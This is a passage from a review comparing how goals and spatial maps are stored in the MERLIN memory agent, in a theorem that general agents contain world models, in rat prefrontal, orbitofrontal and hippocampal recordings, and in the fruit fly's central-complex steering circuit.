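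*Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent called MERLIN that keeps its memories in a table. One part of the agent learns to predict what the agent will observe and how much reward will follow. This part compresses each moment into 200 numbers and writes them to a new row. Both it and the part that chooses actions can retrieve rows by their similarity to a query.

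In one task, MERLIN had to find a goal in an unfamiliar building with up to seven rooms, and then find it again from random starting points. After a few visits, a decoder could place the goal on a grid of 15 × 15 squares with an average error of 1.67 squares. The agent retrieves rows from its memory table in three ways at once, and in all five trained agents, each way came to retrieve different rows. One retrieved rows that the agent had written just ahead of its current location, another retrieved rows from doorways along the route, and the third retrieved rows from near the goal. Goal and route are therefore partly in different rows, and an experimenter could overwrite some without changing the others. Wayne and colleagues instead removed whole components, such as the table or the prediction of reward. The agent then did worse or learned more slowly, but this doesn't show which rows hold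 the goal.

In a second task, the map comes before the goal. MERLIN explores a T-maze with a different object in each arm, then collects apples in a long corridor for a while. Back in the maze, it finds the doors to both arms closed and a glass box displaying one of the two objects. It has one chance to open the door to that object. MERLIN learned to do this, while the agents trained only on reward chose at random. Because either object could be the target, MERLIN had to store which object was in which arm before it knew its goal. This is good behavioural evidence that a map can exist before the goal does, though the two may still become mixed once the agent sees the box.

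A third task is the most similar to a T-maze with a cue. For the first five steps, the agent receives a written instruction to fetch an object of a certain colour from a room of a certain colour. Classifiers could recover the instruction's words at any later point in the episode from the recurrent state and the memory rows that the agent had just retrieved. Because the classifiers used both, either the recurrent state preserved the instruction or the agent kept looking it up, as a transformer can.

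### What the experiments changed

The table shows how each agent gets its goal and how far the researchers went beyond decoding.

| Study | Source of the goal | What researchers decoded | What they changed inside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wijmans and colleagues | Every observation | Floor plan, past positions, collisions | Gave the whole state to a second agent |
| Dwivedi and colleagues | Every observation | Target, clear paths, distance from the start | Fixed selected units at their average |
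| Pasukonis and colleagues | Every observation | Walls, object positions | Nothing |
| Mirowski and colleagues | Exploration | Agent's position | Nothing |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | No cue; the agent finds food | Past and future positions | Nothing while the agent ran; removed memory or the position task before training |
| Wayne and colleagues, navigation | Exploration | Goal's position | Removed whole components |
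| Wayne and colleagues, instructions | The first five steps only | The instruction | Nothing |

None of these studies replaced either the stored goal or the map and then checked the other. The ablations by Dwivedi and colleagues come closest, but they removed information about the target instead of replacing it, and the target was still in the input.

MERLIN's instruction task would suit the full test. An experimenter could take two runs in the same building with different instructions and swap the memory rows the agent wrote during the first five steps. If the agent looks up the instruction in memory, it should fetch the object named in the other run's instruction and still find its way between the rooms. If it keeps following its own instruction, the goal is probably in the recurrent state, and the experimenter would have to swap that too, at moments when both runs are in the same place.

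### A world model in the policy

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the current state in full and always has at least two actions. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps to accomplish in order, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

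Let P be the probability that a certain action in one state leads to a certain other state. From the agent's policy alone, one can then compute an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and n = 51, the estimate of a perfect agent's model is off by at most 0.1. For an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, the limit rises to 0.14. Longer goals lower this limit, so even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals.

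The proof works by giving the agent pairs of incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. As a rough illustration, suppose the agent will try to open a stiff door 100 times. With its first action, it must commit either to opening the door at most 60 times or to opening it more than 60 times. An agent that is good at achieving goals will pick the likelier outcome. If its choice switches when the threshold is raised to about 70, the door opens on roughly 70% of attempts. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent's goals concern only the next state, its policy need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

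They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents became able to achieve longer goals.

The theorem concerns knowledge of an environment's general rules, which is different from the floor plan in a blind agent's hidden state. The agent in the theorem can always see the environment and receives the goal as an input, so it doesn't have to remember where anything is or store the goal.

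Richens and colleagues point out that their method is the third of three related calculations. Planning derives behaviour from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from behaviour and a world model, and their method derives the world model from behaviour and goals. Because each calculation needs two of the three, an experimenter who knows only that an edit changed an agent's route can't tell whether it changed the goal or the map, which was also the difficulty with the cheese channels.

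The theorem also does not determine how the agent stores what it knows, since the estimate depends only on the policy. Imagine two agents that always act alike. One is a planner that keeps a list of transition probabilities and computes a route to whatever goal it receives. The other has a huge table that gives the right action for every combination of history and goal. The method recovers the same world model from both. In the planner, lowering the probability that a certain door opens would change the routes to all the rooms behind it. To make the same change in the table, an experimenter would have to rewrite the entries for each goal separately, because no single entry represents the door.

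## Remembered destinations in the rat brain

The full test of separability can't be run in animals, because nobody can copy the state of one rat's brain into another. But neuroscientists can record a few hundred neurons at once and use light to silence or excite a whole group of them. Three studies recorded neurons in rats that had to run to a destination with no visible marker, and two of the studies also interfered with the neurons. Their results seem at first to conflict on whether the front of the brain holds the destination.

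### Three goals, three starts and three routes

Böhm and Lee (2020), in *Canonical goal-selective representations are absent from prefrontal cortex*, used the maze mentioned earlier, in which the rat learns its route only after the delay. Three goals lie around an outer ring, and three bridges connect the ring to the centre. At the start of a trial, lights guide the rat across one bridge to one of the goals, where it gets a small reward. It returns to the centre and all the bridges drop. The rat then pokes its nose into three ports until one sounds a tone, and must keep its nose there for about 3 seconds. One bridge then rises, and the rat gets a large reward if it goes back to the same goal, this time without lights.

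The goal, the port and the bridge vary independently, which gives 27 combinations. During the 3 seconds, the rat can know where it has to end up but not which way it will have to go. With three goals, it also can't run to a favourite by default and remember only the exceptions. For two of the three rats, the correct goal was the only one whose light did not blink, so they were less likely to be remembering a flashing light instead of a place.

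The rats needed 3.5 to 6 months of training and then chose correctly in 77% of trials, compared with 33% for guessing. They did about as well when they had to take a different bridge from earlier in the trial. When the goal was next to the available bridge, they took the shorter way round in 81% to 95% of trials, depending on the rat. An animal that remembers a place should behave this way, and a remembered turn or route would not produce this behavior.

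Böhm and Lee recorded neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area near the midline at the front of the brain that rats need to solve simpler memory mazes. They then trained probes, which neuroscientists call decoders, on the recordings. While a rat stood at a goal in the first part of a trial, a decoder could identify the goal with 94% accuracy. During the delay, decoders could easily identify the port the rat was at from the same neurons, but none could identify the goal it was remembering.

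The researchers looked for the goal in every form that other laboratories had reported. The activity pattern from the rat's visit to the goal did not come back during the delay, either steadily or in short episodes. Using four kinds of classifier and time bins from 0.1 seconds to the whole delay, they found no steady change in firing rates and no sequence of firing that distinguished the goals. They also found no sign that the neurons encoded the goal's direction from the rat or used a separate code for each of the nine pairs of start and goal. The remembered goal did not affect when neurons fired relative to the brain's slower electrical rhythms, or how strongly pairs of neurons fired together.

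Well-trained rats might no longer need this area for the task, so in two further sessions Böhm and Lee rotated the maze by 60°, which put each goal midway between two of the old positions. The rats made many more errors and then gradually improved, but the decoders still could not find the goal during the delay.

### When the head gives the goal away

At other moments in the trial, the decoders could predict the goal. But Böhm and Lee also trained decoders on the positions of two small lights attached to the rat's head instead of on neural data, and these could predict the goal over a very similar time course.

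Suppose a neuron fires faster whenever the rat's head points left. When the bridge rises, a rat that wants the left-hand goal starts to turn left, so the neuron's firing predicts the goal. But the neuron would fire the same way if the rat turned left because of a noise. On the way back from a goal, the rat's position also reveals where it has just been. Successful decoding at these moments is therefore weak evidence of memory, although the neurons could encode both the head's direction and the goal. Separating the two requires comparing trials in which the head is in the same position but the goals differ.

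The nose port kept the rats from marking the goal with the direction of their heads, as the macaques and the artificial agent seemed to do with their eyes. While a rat held its nose there, decoders trained on the head lights predicted the goal no better than chance. The lights could not show whether the rat was leaning or how its feet were placed.

### What a negative result can exclude

Böhm and Lee analysed 97, 84 and 68 neurons in the three rats, after excluding cells with unstable firing and likely inhibitory cells. Each rat completed between 62 and 110 correct trials, for a total of 236. The researchers argue that they had enough data to detect effects as large as those reported in simpler tasks, because they could identify the start location during the delay and the goal at other times from the same data.

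The analysis could still have missed a weak signal. By a rough calculation, a decoder guessing among three goals without any information would score between about 27% and 39% on 236 trials in 19 out of 20 experiments. If the neurons carried only enough information for a score of 37%, that score would be indistinguishable from chance. The decoder's true accuracy would have to be about 42% to give an 80% chance of detecting the signal.

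The number of neurons recorded also matters. If one neuron in 20 responded strongly to the remembered goal, a sample of 68 would miss all of them only 3% of the time, but if one in 100 did, it would miss them about half the time.

A weak signal spread over many neurons is also hard to rule out. Suppose each of 97 neurons fires slightly more for one of two goals, by a tenth of its usual variation between trials, and the neurons vary independently. A decoder given every neuron's preference would pick the right goal 69% of the time, but one that had to estimate the preferences from 20 trials per goal would be right only about 56% of the time. Other parts of the rat's brain receive signals from far more neurons and had months of training to adjust to them.

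The analyses would also miss a new pattern that appeared at a different time after the start of the delay in each trial, and they might miss silent storage in the synapses. So the result makes a strong, regular code for the goal in these neurons very unlikely, but a rare, weak or irregular one remains possible.

It's still surprising, because rats in simpler tasks do show such activity. *Comparative Overview of Visuospatial Working Memory in Monkeys and Rats*, a review, describes a task for head-fixed rats. A light comes on at the left or right, and after a delay, typically 2 seconds, the rat has to lick a spout on that side. One medial prefrontal neuron fired more throughout the delay on "left" trials. But the rat could prepare to lick left as soon as it saw the light, so the neuron may have encoded a planned movement. *Neuronal representation of working memory in the medial prefrontal cortex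 of rats* reports that all the delay cells fired only briefly, at different points in the delay, and suggests that they pass the memory from one to the next.

Planned movement probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Böhm and Lee cite two earlier rodent studies that found no goal-specific delay activity in part of this area, even though the animals in one of them could plan their turn. A third study, similar in design to that one, did find such activity.

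### A destination before departure

Results from the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eye sockets, are very different. Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021), in *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, trained rats on a straight track 2 metres long with ten water wells, 20 cm apart. Only two wells gave water at a time, and the rat had to alternate between them, licking for 1 to 2 seconds before the water came. After the rat made at least six correct visits in a row, the researchers switched to a new pair. They signalled the change by lighting all ten wells and filling the two new ones in advance.

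No cue signals the destination of each run. The rat has to remember the current pair of wells and work out which one comes next from the well where it is standing. Keeping track of the destination is easier here than in the three-goal maze, because a rat that forgets it before leaving can work it out again.

The researchers recorded 68 to 328 neurons at a time in 18 sessions with four rats. They trained a decoder on activity around the rat's departure and around its arrival at the same destination, so the decoder had to find a pattern common to both. On average, the neurons represented the well where the rat was standing until 0.7 seconds before it set off. Activity representing the destination appeared 1.1 seconds before departure and lasted until arrival. In single trials the switch was abrupt, and the activity did not represent the wells in between.

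Basu and colleagues measure accuracy by the probability that the decoder assigned to the correct well, rather than by the percentage of correct guesses. The rats used six to ten wells per session, so a decoder without information would assign each well a probability of about 0.14 on average. Basu and colleagues plot this probability on a scale marked up to 0.4. The signal was consistent across sessions, but at any one moment the decoder gave the correct well a probability far below 1.

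A decoder could do better than 0.14 even if the neurons didn't encode the destination. A rat that runs right from the third well can't be going to the first or second, so neurons that encode only the running direction would help. To allow for this, the researchers trained decoders on data in which they had shuffled the destinations among runs in the same direction, and did the same for runs of similar length, speed or acceleration. The decoder trained on the unshuffled data did better than all of these.

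Basu and colleagues also applied the decoder they had trained on correct runs to the start of runs that ended at a wrong well. It identified the wrong well as accurately as it identified the right one on correct runs. The activity therefore follows the rat's choice, not the location of the water. It could still represent either a goal or a mistaken belief about which well has water, since the rat would run to the same well in both cases.

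### A goal code at right angles to the changing activity

Individual orbitofrontal neurons change their firing markedly during a run, but the destination stays readable. The population's activity follows a path of similar shape for every destination, and the paths stay apart. The direction that best separates the destinations is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the activity is moving, so the activity can change a great deal without coming to resemble the activity for another destination.

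To see whether the activity at departure determines what follows, Basu and colleagues fitted a simple model,

x(t) = x(t−1) + x(t−1)A,

where x is the list of firing rates and A is a matrix that is the same for every destination. They fitted a new A for every half second of the run. Starting from the activity at departure, the model produced paths similar to the real ones for the next 2.5 seconds, and the destination became easier to decode along the way. On error runs, the simulated activity evolved towards the wrong well. This is what one would expect if the network carried the goal forward by itself. But the researchers had first filtered the data to keep mainly the activity that separates destinations, so the model did not have to predict everything else the neurons were doing.

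The orbitofrontal map of destinations doesn't seem to rely on the brain's best-known map of space, which is in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. According to *The orbitofrontal cortex forms a context-generalized spatial schema that preserves topology*, the orbitofrontal map stayed the same when rats did the task in another room or on a track of a different shape, and it survived damage to either area.

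### Disturbing the destination

Basu and colleagues then made orbitofrontal neurons in three other rats respond to light. They chose pulses that excited the neurons without affecting the rats' movement. When the pulses lasted 40 seconds, the rats immediately began making more errors, and the effect gradually wore off afterwards. Six-second pulses caused more errors on the next run if they began as the rat set off than if they began as it started to lick. In the Max Planck Society press release *The goal in mind*, Basu recalls that one rat, which had been almost perfect, walked straight past the correct well.

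The rats had largely recovered by the following run, so they had not forgotten which pair of wells was in use. That memory must be stored elsewhere or in a form that the pulses don't erase. The pulses disturbed either the choice of the next destination or the rat's ability to keep it in mind during the run. They did not set a particular well as the destination, so the experiment is closer to ablation than to a state transplant, and the evidence that this activity encodes the destination comes from the decoder.

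*Keeping the goal in mind* (Spiers, 2008) discusses a human case that is similar in some ways, a man with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which includes orbitofrontal areas. He knew his home town well but often ended up in the wrong place. He did much better when the researchers had him rehearse the destination at regular intervals, but showing him something unrelated at the same intervals did not help. Two-thirds of his failed trips ended at places he knew from his work or hobbies. An old preference seems to have taken over once he had lost the current goal, but this is one patient, and Spiers suggests that he also had trouble suppressing familiar routes.

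### The same map with different goals

Golipour and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Basu, used the 2-metre track again but with three wells in use. Two were always at the ends, and the third was somewhere in the middle. The rat ran from one end to the middle, on to the other end, and back the same way. The middle well stayed in one place for a block of 4 to 15 round trips, moved for a second block, and returned to its first position for a third. The researchers use "goal state" to mean this arrangement of rewarded wells, not the next well on the rat's route.

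The recordings covered 1,861 neurons in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, in nine rats. Many neurons there are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a certain spot. A decoder trained separately on each block located the rat with an average error of 12.7 cm, and one trained on all the blocks together had an error of 12.6 cm. If moving the goal had changed where the cells fired, the second decoder should have done worse.

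The goal did affect how strongly the cells fired. Among place cells that kept the same location throughout, 40.2% changed their firing rate when the middle well moved. Across cells with spatial tuning, the pattern of activity at the same positions on the track had a correlation of 0.614 between the first and second blocks and 0.774 between the first and third. Gradual drift in hippocampal activity would not explain this difference, because drift would make the first and third blocks, which are the farthest apart in time, the least alike.

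Golipour and colleagues then looked for directions in the population's activity that track position or goal state. One goal component accounted for 4.9% of the variance and two position components for 40.1%, and the goal component was nearly at right angles to the other two. Although the goal component accounted for little of the variance, a decoder identified the goal state with 71% accuracy from 2-second stretches of CA1 activity, whether the rat was running or licking.

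The right angles are less remarkable than they sound. In a space with 207 dimensions, one for each neuron in an average session, two random directions are typically within 4° of a right angle. Real activity varies along far fewer dimensions, so random directions would not be quite that close, but near-orthogonality still doesn't require a special mechanism. The researchers also made the axes exactly orthogonal before testing what each one encodes, which helps to keep goal information out of the position axes.

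The goal and position can also be easy to read separately but hard to edit separately. Suppose a place cell fires at the west end of the track, at 10 spikes per second in one goal state and 14 in the other, and is silent at the east end. The goal changes the cell's rate by 4 in the west and by 0 in the east, and this mixed term makes an edit depend on where the agent is. If an experimenter added 4 spikes per second to this cell while the rat was in the east, the extra spikes would bias a position decoder's estimate toward the west.

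### Silencing a relay to the hippocampus

The hippocampus may receive the goal state from elsewhere. Golipour and colleagues also recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex and the nucleus reuniens, a small part of the thalamus that connects the prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus. Decoders identified the goal state with 75% accuracy in both areas, and the signal switched within one or two round trips after the middle well moved. Decoding position from these areas was much less accurate, with errors of 38 and 41 cm.

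In four rats, the researchers used light to silence neurons in the nucleus reuniens while they recorded from CA1.

| Measured in the rats | Without silencing | With silencing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in decoding goal state from CA1 | 72.8% | 65.6% |
| Extra separation between blocks with different goals | 2.81 | 1.64 |
| Place cells whose firing rate depended on the goal state | 39.1% | 29.6% |
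| Error in decoding position from CA1 | 10.9 cm | 11.9 cm |
| Correct performance of the task | 89.5% | 86.5% |

The first three changes were statistically significant and the last two were not. The "extra separation", which fell by 42%, is how much farther apart the activity was in blocks with different goals than in blocks with the same goal, in arbitrary units. The decoder's advantage over the 50% accuracy expected from guessing fell by about a third.

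Silencing had no detectable effect on the position map. Given the reported uncertainty, it might have increased the position error by up to about 3 cm, which is small compared with the 20 cm between wells. This result goes further than reading the goal and position signals along separate axes, because silencing weakened the goal signal and left the position signal nearly unchanged. It is not the full test, because the researchers weakened the goal state but did not replace it with the other one.

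Silencing the nucleus reuniens also affected hippocampal activity before the rat set off. While a rat stands still, CA1 neurons often fire in rapid sequences that trace a path along the track. Before runs to the middle well, these sequences usually covered the stretch up to the well and dropped off sharply beyond it, and they shifted when the well moved. During silencing, they no longer adapted reliably to the well's position.

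Yet the rats kept going to the right wells. The data don't rule out a drop of up to about 10 percentage points, but earlier work cited by Golipour and colleagues also found that rats with hippocampal damage still learn and perform the task. In this maze, the goal state in CA1 may therefore resemble the number k in the toy network, which a probe can read even though the agent's choice doesn't depend on it. The researchers propose that the goal state helps with planning in more complex surroundings.

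### A goal for one run and a state for many

| | Böhm and Lee | Basu and colleagues | Golipour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the rat knows its destination | A cue on every trial | The current pair of wells and its own position | The current three wells, its position and its direction |
| When the goals change | Every trial, at random | After at least six correct runs | After 4 to 15 round trips |
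| Areas recorded | Medial prefrontal cortex | Orbitofrontal cortex | CA1, medial prefrontal cortex, nucleus reuniens |
| Next destination before departure | Not found | Found | Not found in medial prefrontal cortex or nucleus reuniens |
| Arrangement of goals over many runs | Not applicable | Not tested separately | Found in all three areas |

The two studies of medial prefrontal cortex agree more than their titles suggest. Golipour and colleagues could not decode the next well above chance at the moment the rat set off. They did find the arrangement of wells represented in this area, and that arrangement stayed the same for many runs. In Böhm and Lee's task, all three goals were in use throughout and only the cue changed, so there was no such arrangement to find.

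The brain may store a goal that stays the same for several minutes differently from one that the rat sees only once. If the same wells keep giving water, repeated rewards can change the connections between neurons, and activity can settle into a pattern that each new run renews. A goal seen once has to last without repetition. In an artificial agent, the repeatedly rewarded goal would fall somewhere between a preference in the weights and a goal in the hidden state. It is also closer to a belief about the surroundings, since it concerns which wells contain water.

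A block design also makes a signal easier to find. Thirst, alertness and many other things change slowly over a session, so they can differ between blocks and help a decoder tell the blocks apart. Golipour and colleagues checked for this by dividing single blocks into three parts and training decoders to distinguish the middle part from the other two. The real goal states were easier to tell apart than these parts, so slow changes don't explain the whole signal. In Böhm and Lee's task the goals changed in random order, so slow changes could hardly have helped.

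The orbitofrontal result fits with this if the rat works out each destination shortly before it leaves. The rat can do that by remembering the pair of wells and knowing where it is, so the orbitofrontal cortex would have to hold the destination only until the rat arrives. That would explain why the rats recovered on the run that followed the light pulses. It would not explain how rats solve the three-goal maze, where they can't work out the goal again if it fades from memory during the delay. Böhm and Lee did not record from the orbitofrontal cortex, so the goal may have been stored there.

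Newer work complicates a division by timescale. *Hierarchical goal representations within prefrontal subregions for navigation* (Shen, 2026), a conference abstract, describes rats or similar animals that alternated between two final goals and passed through the same intermediate stop each time. Orbitofrontal neurons encoded the immediate destination of each stage. Medial prefrontal neurons encoded the final goal throughout, including on the way to the stop, even though that goal changed with each trip. Disturbing the orbitofrontal cortex impaired the current stage, while disturbing the medial prefrontal cortex at any point led to errors in the final choice. *The medial prefrontal cortex is required for prospective navigation* (Lee, Cho and Jo, 2026) also concludes that animals need this area when they have to anticipate the next location. In that study, the location was a platform that moved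 around a pool by the same angle on every trial.

On this account, the medial prefrontal cortex can hold a goal for a single trip. But when two goals alternate, activity left over from the previous trip would predict the next goal equally well. In Böhm and Lee's maze, where the previous trial barely predicts the current goal, the signal was missing.

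## How a remembered direction becomes steering in the fly

None of the rat experiments traced a destination all the way to the movements that reach it. Researchers have come much closer in the fruit fly *Drosophila*, because they have mapped the connections between its neurons and can record, excite or silence one type of neuron at a time. The central complex, a group of structures in the middle of the insect brain, helps flies steer.

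*Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how three types of neuron in this region turn a goal into steering. EPG neurons represent the fly's heading, the direction it is facing. FC2 neurons represent its goal, the direction in which it is trying to walk. PFL3 neurons receive both signals and make the fly turn. Heading and goal are compass directions, such as north-west, so the PFL3 neurons have to convert them into a turn to the left or right of the fly's body.

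### Separating the goal from the heading

The researchers held each fly in place on a floating ball, surrounded by a screen showing a vertical blue bar. When the fly turned, the bar moved around the screen as a distant object like the sun would. Hungry, warm flies often pick an arbitrary angle to the bar and keep walking at that angle for hundreds of body lengths.

The EPG neurons form a bump of activity that moves around a ring as the fly turns, like a compass needle. The FC2 neurons form another bump in the fan-shaped body, whose columns correspond to different directions. While the fly walks steadily towards its goal, its heading and goal are the same, so neither bump's position shows whether it represents the heading or the goal.

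To separate the fly's heading from its goal, the researchers made the bar jump by 90° every two minutes and held it still for 2 seconds after each jump. To the fly, this looks as if something has rotated it. Its heading has changed, but its goal probably hasn't, since it typically turns back afterwards. During the 2 seconds, the EPG bump moved by about 90° on average, while the FC2 bump stayed where it was.

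The main analysis used only 7% of the jumps, partly because it required the fly to return to within 30° of its earlier course. Choosing trials by their outcome could favour those in which the FC2 bump happened not to move. But the result was much the same when the researchers dropped both this requirement and the requirement of a long, straight walk, which let them use 59% of the jumps. Beetz, Kraus and el Jundi (2023), in *Neural representation of goal direction in the monarch butterfly brain*, found similar neurons in monarch butterflies. The neurons' responses followed the butterfly's goal direction when the researchers reset that direction, but did not follow its heading when they disturbed its compass.

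### Setting the goal with a laser

These recordings alone don't establish that the fly uses the FC2 bump, so Mussells Pires and colleagues made the FC2 neurons sensitive to light and used a laser to excite them at one of two places, about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. They alternated between the two, for 30 seconds at a time. If the bump's position sets the goal, the fly should walk in nearly opposite directions. In 16 flies, the average headings for the two places differed by 166°, close to the 173° expected from the exact places the laser reached. Control flies without the light-sensitive protein did not switch direction in this way.

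Exciting the same place made different flies walk at different angles to the bar because each fly learns its own offset between the bar and its EPG bump. When the bar is straight ahead, one fly's bump may be at the top of the ring and another's at the bottom. An experimenter who doesn't know the offset can still choose two goals 180° apart, but can't choose "walk towards the bar".

The laser selected a new direction for the fly, much as editing channel 55 sent the mouse to a chosen square, whereas the light pulses in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex only disturbed the destination. However, the researchers didn't record EPG neurons during the stimulation. If the laser had rotated the fly's compass by 180°, the fly would also have walked the other way, because it would have mistaken its heading while its goal stayed the same. Such a rotation is unlikely, because the FC2 neurons send their output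 within the fan-shaped body, the EPG neurons lie in other structures, and the visible bar would have kept correcting the compass.

### The steering rule

Let H be the fly's heading and G its goal, both measured clockwise, and let θ = H − G. If θ is positive, the fly is facing to the right of its goal and should turn left. A single comparison, cos θ, is greatest at the goal and falls equally on both sides, so it can't determine which way to turn. Two copies shifted by an angle φ can:

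L = cos(θ − φ) and R = cos(θ + φ).

L is greatest when the fly faces φ to the right of its goal, and R when it faces φ to the left. Expanding both gives cos θ cos φ ± sin θ sin φ, so

L − R = 2 sin θ sin φ.

The fly turns left if L − R is positive and right if it is negative. If φ is 67.5°, the average shift that the wiring implies, and the fly faces 30° to the right of its goal, then L = cos(−37.5°) = 0.79 and R = cos(97.5°) = −0.13. The difference is 0.92, so the fly turns left. If it faces 30° to the left, the difference is −0.92 and it turns right. The difference is 0 when the fly faces the goal or directly away from it, but when it faces away, a slight deviation to either side makes it turn further in that direction, towards the goal.

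Real neurons can't have negative firing rates, and no single PFL3 neuron computes L or R. There are 24 of them, 12 with output on each side of the brain. In the model of Mussells Pires and colleagues, each neuron adds a heading input to a goal input and passes the sum through a curve f:

rate = f(cos(H − H_pref) + d cos(G − G_pref)), with f(x) = a log(1 + exp(b(x + c))).

H_pref and G_pref are the heading and goal that excite the neuron most, and d is the relative strength of the goal input. The researchers fitted the curve to recordings from single neurons and obtained d = 0.63, a = 29.2 spikes per second, b = 2.17 and c = −0.7. With these values, a neuron at its preferred heading fires at about 63 spikes per second for its preferred goal and 12 for the opposite goal. When the fly faces the opposite way, the same change of goal lowers the rate from 2.7 to 0.2. The goal's effect therefore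 depends on the heading, so the response contains a mixed term like the product gp in the navigation example.

The circuit needs this mixing. If f were a straight line and the neurons' preferences were evenly spaced, the cosines would cancel when summed over the neurons on one side, and nothing about θ would remain. Suppose instead that f squared its input. The square contains

2d cos(H − H_pref) cos(G − G_pref) = d cos(θ − (H_pref − G_pref)) + d cos(H + G − H_pref − G_pref).

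If H_pref − G_pref equals φ in every neuron on the left side, the first part is the same in all of them and the second part cancels in the sum. The sum is then a constant plus a multiple of cos(θ − φ), which is L. On the right side the difference is −φ, which gives R.

The model's turning signal is close to a sine wave and, on average, reaches zero at the goal heading, even though the fitted curve isn't a squaring function and the preferred angles from the wiring diagram are not perfectly regular. The error has a standard deviation of only 0.06° across goals, whereas real flies are far less accurate. The model explains 95% of the variation in the neurons' average responses but only about 30% of the variation from moment to moment.

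Other experiments support the last step, from PFL3 activity to turning. When activity was higher on one side of the brain, the fly turned towards that side about 100 milliseconds later. Exciting the neurons on one side with a laser made the fly turn that way in 92% of trials.

### A direction remembered after the wind stops

A fly that holds an angle to the bar has chosen the direction itself, so the experiment has no cue like the sign in a T-maze. In another task, Mussells Pires and colleagues provided a cue by blowing air at the fly for 30 seconds from a fixed direction relative to the bar, and the fly turned to face the wind. Then the air stopped and the bar jumped by 180°, so a fly that kept walking straight would go the wrong way. Most flies turned back to the direction the wind had come from. The researchers tested each fly with six wind directions, and some flies remembered all six.

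Flies with silenced EPG neurons, which act as the fly's compass, still turned into the wind while it blew but did not return to that direction afterwards. The remembered direction therefore seems to depend on the compass. Blocking the output of roughly 10 of the 24 PFL3 neurons had a smaller effect. Flies with this block held between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer directions than control flies, depending on the experiment, which is about the reduction the model predicted.

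This is good behavioural evidence of a remembered goal, although each wind direction was repeated three times in a row and the researchers scored only the second and third trials. They did not record FC2 neurons in this task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bump was present throughout the delay.

### When the bump stops pointing to the goal

The bump may not be where the fly stores its goal. It weakened when the fly slowed down, and it sometimes drifted while the fly's longer-term course stayed the same. Mussells Pires and colleagues suggest that the goal may instead be stored in the strengths of synapses onto the FC2 neurons, or in some molecular change inside those neurons.

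*A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (Siliciano, Minni and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Flies walked in the dark with wind from a constant direction. Whenever a fly entered a virtual corridor, usually 50 mm wide, the wind carried the smell of vinegar. The flies followed one edge of the corridor. They spent about 5 seconds inside at a time, then walked out into clean air, sometimes for hundreds of millimetres, before returning.

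The wind outside the corridor carries no information about where the odour is, so a fly that heads straight back must remember the direction. Flies typically left at a shallow angle to the edge and came back almost at right angles to it, so they weren't simply reversing course. When the researchers removed the odour altogether, flies that had been following a slanted corridor kept heading in the direction that had led back to it.

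Flies seem to remember a direction rather than a place. In one version of the experiment, the corridor moved 20 mm farther away each time a fly left it. The flies kept going until they reached it instead of searching around the spot where they had last smelled vinegar.

Siliciano and colleagues recorded EPG and FC2 neurons together in six flies. While a fly was in the odour and as it first walked out, its FC2 bump followed its heading. The bump then moved to the direction of the corridor's edge several seconds before the fly turned that way. Silencing the FC2 neurons reduced the number of successful returns.

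If the FC2 bump were the only record of the direction back, the fly would lose that record each time the bump switched to following the fly's heading. The direction must therefore have a longer-lasting trace elsewhere, which the fly uses through the bump. The bump resembles the monkey neurons that stop representing a cue and later represent it again, except that the bump does not disappear in between. A researcher who decoded it while the fly was in the odour would get a clear direction unrelated to the remembered one.

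### How synapses could store an angle

Siliciano and colleagues propose that the trace is stored in synapses within the fan-shaped body. Columnar neurons, such as FC2, each represent one direction. Tangential neurons run across all the columns, and some respond to odours. When the fly crosses the edge of the odour, a tangential neuron could become active and change the strength of its synapse in each column according to the fly's heading.

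A small example shows why this would work. Suppose the synapse in the column for direction α has the strength

w(α) = 1 + 0.5 cos(α − G),

and the tangential neuron fires at a rate u, so that each column receives u × w(α). If G is east, the strengths for north, east, south and west are 1, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. When u is 0, the columns receive nothing from this neuron, but the synapses still hold "east". When u rises to 1, a bump appears in the east column. The tangential neuron's firing contains no information about direction, just as a general signal to all the neurons could revive a silent memory in the monkey model.

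Nobody has yet observed these synapses changing as a fly tracks an odour. The hypothesis is based on the wiring, the flies' behaviour and the timing of the FC2 signal. Another group of neurons could instead hold the direction in its activity.

One candidate is a population of local neurons that connect different columns of the fan-shaped body. *Neural dynamics for working memory and evidence integration during olfactory navigation* describes local neurons whose bump of activity outlasts an odour by several seconds, while the fly keeps moving in the direction it took during the odour. Silencing these neurons made flies less persistent in heading upwind. A few seconds would often be enough to bridge a short visit to the odour, but not the longest excursions.

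Matheson, Lanz and colleagues (2022), in *A neural circuit for wind-guided olfactory navigation*, studied local neurons called hΔC, which receive information about both odour and wind direction and respond most strongly when an odour arrives on wind from a particular direction. Flies with silenced hΔC neurons turned upwind normally at first but strayed off course in the last 5 seconds of the odour, though the difference was only just significant. The wind and odour were still present, so the flies didn't strictly need a memory to stay on course.

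In another experiment, the researchers activated a random set of about 15% of each fly's hΔC neurons. Many flies walked in the same direction each time, but that direction differed between flies, and the position of the active neurons didn't predict it. This could be because each fly's compass has its own offset. The FC2 experiment cancelled out this offset by stimulating two places in the same fly, but each fly here had only one set of active neurons.

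### From a direction to a place

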